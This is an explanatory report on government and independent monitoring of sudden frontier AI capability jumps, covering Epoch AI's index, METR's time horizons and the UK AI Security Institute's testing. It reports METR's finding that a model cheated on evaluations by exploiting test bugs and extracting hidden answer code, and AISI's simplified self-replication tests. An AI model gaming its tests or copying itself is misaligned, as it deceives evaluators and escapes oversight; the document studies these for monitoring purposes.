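# Publicly funded monitoring of sudden advances in frontier AI capability

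## What a capability jump is and why a government might track it

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models and replace them with better ones every few months. Most new models improve on their predecessors by roughly as much as people expected, but some can do far more. Publicly funded monitoring means that a government pays for regular tests of the most capable models, keeps a dated record of the results, and reports any sharp changes. Several public and private bodies already do part of this, but no government appears to run such a programme with a numeric target for how much of the field it must observe.

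### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023 but no longer is. "General-purpose" means the same model can write text, produce computer code or tutor a pupil, and other firms can build products on it. An advance in one frontier model can therefore affect many uses at once.

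Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets anyone compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Jones et al., 2023) reviews how governments could monitor AI. The report, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a high score may mean little outside the benchmark if the developers let test questions into the training data, by accident or on purpose. Other evaluations are more like exercises. For example, testers may build a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and see whether the model can break into it.

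A score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The same model may fail a task with ten minutes and no tools, but pass with a day, a search engine and a place to run code. Results are hard to compare unless testers describe the elicitation they used.

Pre-deployment access lets a tester examine a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, receives this access under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Without it, a tester can't start work until the model is released to everyone, including people who intend harm.

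### Departures from trend

A capability jump is an advance clearly larger than the preceding trend predicted for that date. To identify one, analysts must first measure earlier models on the same scale, fit a line through the results, and decide how far above the line a new result has to be to count, given how widely the earlier results scattered. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by about ten points a year, and models have landed within three points of the line. If a new model arrives six months after the last record, a gain of six points is on trend, while a gain of twenty is a capability jump.

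In real data, the slope of the trend can change as well as its level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of the four had sped up relative to a single straight line. A pair of separate lines predicted those three best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as steep. Nearly every later reasoning model would look like a jump against the old line, but only the original step would if the line were redrawn. Whoever runs a monitoring programme therefore needs to set a rule, before the results come in, for when to redraw the trend.

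Jumps can happen in three ways. The simplest is for a new model to score far above its predecessors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a possible case, on a cyber range with strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

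That is a departure from a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a departure from a fitted trend. The range was new and had no series of earlier scores. Because a model either reaches the goal or does not, a moderate gain in skill can turn repeated failure into repeated success. Mathur adds that a setup error placed both Astra models further inside the network than AISI had intended. The contrast with the older model is still striking, but it does not by itself show how large the jump was.

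Better tools or more computing power can also make an existing model more capable. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's comment that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes part of this effect as inference scaling, where a developer can raise a model's capabilities by letting it run for longer. Because these jumps can happen without a new release, testers who examine each model only once, in the week it comes out, will miss them or credit them to the next model.

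A capability may also exist in a model for months before anyone notices it. AISI described its cyber results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and said that the models' abilities probably exceed what it had shown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), certain issues may appear only in real-world use, where tests before release cannot find them. Its example is a failing (reliance on outdated information), but the same reasoning applies to hidden skills, since testers find what they thought to look for. In these cases, people's knowledge of the model jumps while the model itself stays the same. A catalogue (a programme's dated record of models, measurements and jumps) would need to record both when the model came out and when somebody first measured the ability.

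### The 2021 proposal

A single evaluation cannot reveal a departure from trend. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time so that officials can see changes and use them. The paper's example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark considered both tests valuable but occasional audits, and wanted governments to produce such results continuously. A full monitoring programme has a fixed method, a record of past results and a duty to report.

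Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark published the working paper in August 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was at Anthropic, itself an AI developer. They argued that companies knew what they were building and selling, but governments learned of it late, often by convening experts, which the two thought was too ad hoc and too slow. Officials had already run into trouble, they wrote, with face recognition, manipulated video, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise users. They argued that none of these had arrived without warning, since the underlying techniques had been in research and development for over a decade and researchers publish a large amount of usable data. Governments already use inflation figures to steer the economy and could do something comparable for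 AI.

The paper proposed monitoring both AI systems already in use and new capabilities. Governments would assess whether deployed systems are robust and fair, what harm they cause, and where firms are adopting them. To monitor new capabilities, governments could count publications to see which research fields attract attention, follow scores on established benchmarks, and track the inputs to AI development, such as data, funding and computing power ("compute"). They could also watch chosen fields closely, such as security, where a spike in work on AI for cyberattack might prompt more spending on defence. The paper gave six uses for the results, including early warning, checking compliance with regulation and directing research funds. It is a precursor to the idea of tracking capability jumps, though only a small part of it is about jumps as such.

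They gave government the central role in this work. Officials would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools in public hands, while universities and private contractors could do parts of it. The smallest version would fund a few projects in existing agencies, and the largest would create a new department. They advised starting with pilots because they foresaw that a government could set up a measurement body that has no connection to decision-makers and produces information nobody can use.

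Whittlestone and Clark's proposal has two limits that matter for frontier models. They did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would examine what an ordinary customer could get. They allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats, but officials generally would not see unreleased models. They also did not estimate the scheme's cost.

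Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, and the information gap would widen until a deployment surprised policymakers and led to hurried lawmaking. They also expected other interests to take up the measuring, most likely with the private sector paying for schemes that served narrow commercial ends.

### What only a government can obtain

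Two years later, when there were more trackers to examine, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the same question. It reviewed seven, including Stanford University's AI Index, the European Commission's AI Watch, a database of AI incidents and Epoch AI's database of large models. Annual reports went out of date within months. Some efforts had stopped, or depended on volunteers or on a small organisation that might not last. Epoch AI had to rely on what developers chose to publish and estimate the rest, so it would miss unreleased models altogether. Developers were also publishing less. OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left the model's size, training data and compute out of its technical report on GPT-4.

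The institute argues that some monitoring requires legal power and trust that only a government has. A government can require developers to report compute and training data in a standard form, and can make cloud providers ask their customers for the same documents. It can also receive commercially sensitive information that a company would not give to a university or a competitor, and exchange findings with other governments. The institute adds that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who sees information that is dangerous to publish.

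They acknowledged that British powers mostly apply only within the UK, while developers build many frontier capabilities elsewhere. They also noted that compute is a useful stand-in for capability at present but could become a worse one as methods grow more efficient. One of the pilots they recommended was simply to ask companies to tell the government before they begin a large training run.

Since both documents were written, governments have founded public institutes for this kind of testing. One of them, AISI, was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 2021 prediction is now hard to judge because it described a world in which governments did nothing.

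### The case against, and the reply

Proponents of public monitoring have conceded much of the case against it. Developers already test their own models, and outside groups publish trackers. A public programme might repeat this work with less knowledge of the models than their developers have. If several agencies ask for the same data, companies spend time on forms and may share less.

The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that private trackers are worth supporting, but that a government which relies on them sees only what companies disclose. This seems right for unreleased models and for compute. The argument is much weaker for public benchmarks, where a second set of scores adds little more than a check. To avoid repeated requests, a single body could make them on behalf of all the others, as Mulani and Whittlestone suggest in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the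 UK* (June 2023).

The objection that governments move too slowly is harder to answer. In March 2023 the British government announced central functions to watch for AI risks, but the first versions were not due for more than a year. Specialists also struggle to keep up. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and models broke it the first time AISI used it. Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal would have avoided part of the problem by having companies do most of the testing. Developers would voluntarily report on their evaluations and compute, ideally at least a month before training and again a month before release, and a team of three would read the reports. Such a team could start quickly, but it would rely on the companies' own accounts of their models, restoring some of the dependence that public monitoring was supposed to end.

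The results might also help rivals. A leaked report could show a competitor how a company trained its model, or show a criminal what the model is good for. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak, and proposed that only a few trusted staff should see unredacted reports. They based this on existing rules for sharing information about cyber threats, but gave no evidence on how often such arrangements fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's authors hoped that knowing other countries' progress would calm competition between governments. It might if the rival turns out to be behind, but a government that learns it has fallen behind could compete harder.

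Mulani and Whittlestone also raised the objection that a company required to report every worrying test result has a reason to run fewer tests that might produce one. They suggested giving companies assurances about how officials may use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. Either would have a drawback for the public, since a regulator that promises not to act on a result gives up part of the reason for wanting it.

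Still, learning about a jump late is risky. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because others would already have copies. If he is right, a warning after release has lost most of its value, and when testers get access to a model matters as much as how good their test is.

Four questions help to compare programmes that monitor AI models, asteroids or disease outbreaks. The first is what the programme counts. An asteroid survey can count rocks above a certain size, whereas an AI programme could count models, tests or jumps, and complete coverage would mean something different for each. The second is whether the work is required by law or rests on a promise. The third is who pays, and for how many years. The fourth is who grants access to the thing being observed, and whether they can withdraw it.

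## Independent trackers: Epoch AI and METR

Two private research groups already do much of the measuring that a public programme would need. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR is a 30-person nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and investors study its chart of these estimates for signs that AI progress is speeding up or tapering off. No law requires either group to do this work, and neither can make a company cooperate.

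### How Epoch AI turns many benchmarks into one score

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, which researchers call saturation, even a very large advance barely moves the score. The Epoch Capabilities Index works around this problem by linking 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. If several models have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Analysts can then compare an early model tested only on the old benchmark with a recent model tested only on the new one.

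The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows from a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models pass that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A leap on a single benchmark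 may therefore be due as much to a steep slope as to a large advance.

Epoch estimates these numbers from a table of models' benchmark scores. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the table, and produces a range of plausible values for each. Epoch reports the average of each model's range and a 90 per cent interval around it. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so it does not assume any trend over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting rapid accelerations as one of its uses.

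Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release, and a catalogue would have to keep each edition of the index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. This rule excludes models that the tests can't measure reliably, but it would also exclude a model so far ahead that it scored above 90 per cent on almost everything, at least until somebody wrote harder tests.

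*General capability*, an essay on such scales, likens the index to IQ. The index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150. This matters less for comparing two neighbouring models than for tracking progress over several years, when an uneven scale could make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down.

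### One jump, two baselines

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, scores 130.0 on the index. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released on 12 September, scores 135.9, which raised the best score by 5.9 points in 84 days. On a benchmark where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50 per cent, a gain of that size would raise the expected score to about 62 per cent if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope, or 78 per cent if it had ARC-AGI's.

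Whether this 5.9-point rise was a jump depends on how large a rise was expected over 84 days. Epoch estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a little over half as fast before then. Multiplying the yearly rate by 84/365 gives the expected rise. Subtracting that from 5.9 gives the excess, and dividing the excess by the monthly rate converts it into months of progress.

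| | Rate after April 2024 | Rate before April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year | 15 | about 7.9 |
| Expected rise in 84 days | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Excess over expectation | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Excess in months of progress | about 2 | about 6 |

The same two scores give a jump of six months at the slower rate of progress or two months at the faster one. An analyst working in September 2024 would have had little data from after April and would probably have used the slower rate. The faster rate comes from a line fitted later, through o1-preview and the models that followed it, so the baseline already includes part of the jump. A catalogue could record both figures, with the date of each fit.

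Neither figure shows whether the advance was clearly larger than the trend predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because it is one of the scale's two fixed points, so all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from o1-preview's score. If that score could be off by three points, an excess of 2.4 might be noise, while an excess of 4.1 would be harder to dismiss.

Estimates of the current rate are closer together. Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At these rates, the index would rise 3.2 or 3.8 points in 84 days, a small difference compared with the one between the rates before and after April 2024.

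### How METR derives a time horizon

METR measures capability in a more intuitive unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out METR's current procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

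Staff then connect the model to scaffolding, adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and run the model six times on each task in the main set. They check the roughly 1,000 runs for cheating. Finally, they fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

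where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If h were two hours and k were 1, the model would have an 80 per cent chance on a task of 30 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's results can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a colleague who knows it.

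The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four. A model with five times the horizon of the previous year's best would therefore be well ahead of the seven-month trend but well behind the four-month trend.

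### Where the measurements ran out in 2026

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because the failures set the upper limit of its estimate. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The bottom of that range is below the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the apparent doubling was compatible with little or no progress.

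In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound shows that the model is strong, but not how far it lies above the trend. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and some of the specialists would fail.

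A month later, cheating made a different measurement unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffolding. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- About 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours.
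- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.
- About 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs removes evidence from several of the long tasks that matter most. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That may have been a sensible judgment about risk, but a monitor can't use the trend to rule out a departure from it.

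The test set-up can matter as much as the scoring rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments from the ARC Prize Foundation, with scaffolding called the Provider Adapter. With the foundation's neutral Standard scaffolding it scored 62.7 per cent, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The foundation's president called the result "a meaningful step change", and the lower score may well deserve that description. But anyone who compared an older model's Standard score with Astra's 99.9 per cent would mistake the 37 points gained from scaffolding for progress in the model. A monitoring programme could use the neutral set-up for its trend and separately record the highest score, which is closer to what a determined user could get.

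METR published an expanded set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to help with AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but results were weaker on the judgment tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

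Similar gaps between tests and ordinary work appear elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most, well below METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

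Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using such company data, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do and that the gap is widening. The first claim seems right for messy work. The second is harder to judge, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as they improve. Epoch AI, which found that progress has sped up, notes that the measures showing this mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train models intensively. A private tracker that relies on automatic scoring will be best at detecting jumps in those fields.

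### What changed with access to unreleased models

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

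With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out and point to a faster trend. The numbers are less decisive, since the newer models raised Anthropic's previously published factor from 1.7 to 1.9, well within the interval. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Still, a tracker limited to released models would have had to leave the question open for longer.

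Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosure is better than silent editing, but a public body justifying a decision would need someone who could see the full record.

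### Funding and access

Private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project, provide most of METR's funding, according to The Indian Express. The major AI companies give it computing credits but no money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR still depends on the companies for early access to their models, and each agreement has its own terms.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Both sides understood that this review was for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement and ten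 business days of access for its capability tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days leaves little time to fix any problems.

Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Such access remains at the company's discretion. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR has reported unwelcome findings, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but a company that disliked one could offer less access next time.

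Limited staff time and access also leave gaps in the record. METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete list of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When it revised its task suite in January, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. When a test changes, evaluators have to run the new version on old models as well as new ones to measure a trend, so a public programme could require developers to keep retired models available for testing.

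Epoch AI has relied largely on philanthropic grants, notably from Open Philanthropy, but it has also taken money from OpenAI, whose models it measures. In late 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model, and Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

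Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its agreement had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would be able to check the scores using a separate set that OpenAI could not see. The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had misused its access. But with only a verbal promise between the funder and the tester as assurance, outsiders could not tell in December whether the o3 score reflected a real jump or a model that had seen the answers.

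## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI comes closer than any other public body to running a full monitoring programme for frontier models. British taxpayers fund it, so it does not depend on philanthropists or on the companies whose models it measures for money. It has tested the same kinds of ability since 2023, and it publishes some of the trends. But it has no legal power to obtain a model, so developers can refuse access.

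### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace was "surprising even to them". The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which spent four months building a team that could evaluate frontier models. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

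The new body would test models before and after release and study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that people could build powerful systems faster than they could make them safe, and that the first step was to understand what the systems could do.

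In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its remit to serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject named in the 2023 announcement. The institute kept its tests of dangerous capabilities, but no statute defines what it must measure, so a future minister could drop those too.

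AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no separate legal status. According to its website, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in the Cabinet Office and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering questions about AISI.

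The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom have worked at AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. Whittlestone and Clark had worried that a measurement body would have no connection to decision-makers. AISI's connections are unusually close, but they depend on individuals and could lapse when those people leave.

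### What AISI costs

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The American testing centre gets about an eighth as much, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and distributes more than £15 million in research grants. Other researchers also use the computing facilities, so their full value should not be counted as part of AISI's budget.

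Three larger figures are also quoted, but none is an annual budget. They are £240 million from 2025, £120 million that the October 2026 Budget reportedly added, and their sum, £360 million. The £240 million would come to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four, and AISI's own figure of £66 million is between the two. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years.

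10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces another £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This figure covers much more than AISI. If the £120 million is AISI's share of it, that share is a little under a quarter.

For a monitoring programme, how long the funding lasts matters as much as the amount. In 2023 the government promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade, and AISI describes its resources as long-term. This funding is more secure than the grants that support most private trackers, but a later government could still cut it without changing any law.

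### How AISI chooses and tests models

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models on general abilities. One rough guide was training compute, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. AISI acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. It wanted to develop "a robust methodology" for deciding which systems could bring "concerning capability jumps" and so deserved tracking.

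Compute is a poor guide to some of the most important jumps in capability. It would not single out a model trained with modest compute but a much better method, or an old model connected to new scaffolding. The Frontier AI Trends Report, published a year later, describes a focus on the frontier models that people are most likely to use in high-stakes settings, with open-source models added where relevant. These priorities are sensible but do not predict which model's capabilities will jump. It is unclear whether AISI now has the method it wanted in 2024.

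AISI tests some models before release and some afterwards, partly to build a baseline for later comparisons. In 2024 it also described a better schedule, in which testing would continue throughout a model's life. Testers would re-examine a model when it passed the previous best score during training, when its developer added a tool or a major update, or when outsiders found a new way to draw out its abilities. This would catch jumps that happen without a new release, but it would require far more access, because only the developer knows when a model in training has passed the previous best score.

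Pre-release tests have tight deadlines, so AISI piloted a three-tier approach in which a surprising result at one tier triggers more intensive work at the next.

| Tier | What testers do | When they use it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | First look at a model | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Tailored elicitation, new attack methods, some expert probing | Tier 1 suggests a relevant rise over the previous best | One to two weeks |
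| 3 | Full expert probing, sometimes trials with human users | A significant capability jump, or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

In this scheme, a jump is a finding and also triggers further testing. The drawback is that tier 1, which takes the least effort, decides whether a model is tested further. AISI has little confidence that tier 1 shows the most a model can do, and it listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question. A model whose new skill appears only with careful elicitation might never reach tier 2. If the tiers run one after another, two to four weeks could also pass before the most thorough tests begin. A programme could guard against missed skills by sending a few randomly chosen models to the higher tiers, whatever their tier 1 scores.

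Many of the automated tests are open-ended questions. Another AI model, calibrated against human experts' scores, grades the answers using an expert's marking scheme. To test cyber skills, AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. A computer can score these immediately because the model either finds the text or does not.

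Other tests need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, either taking it through the steps of a particular crime or giving it a broad goal to see how far it gets. In human uplift studies, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another uses only existing tools such as search engines. These studies are the most informative about real danger, but they take too long to repeat for every model. AISI therefore uses them to work out which level of ability should cause concern, then checks models against that level with quicker tests.

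AISI tunes a model's set-up on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, so that the tuning does not inflate the result. It also built Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, so outsiders can use the same software. But they cannot repeat the most sensitive tests, because AISI withholds the details to prevent misuse.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI has since published results on particular cyber ranges, such as Zero Energy. The Trends Report combines results from many models. In 2024 AISI considered the science too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

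### Two years of results

The Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, was AISI's first public account of trends across its own tests. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI generally ran each task ten times on each model.

AISI sorted cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. On apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience, models' average success rate rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

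AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40 per cent lower than the experts in biology. By 2025, the best model scored about 60 per cent higher than the experts, which implies a score of about 61 per cent.

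Laboratory work requires more than correct answers, so AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders scored these out of ten, and anything below five lacked an essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. In a separate study of protocols for recovering viruses, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one if they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. A novice who writes a feasible protocol may still be far from able to carry out the experiment successfully.

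Models were less successful at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

AISI also tests whether models can work without supervision. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40 per cent. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. AISI had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

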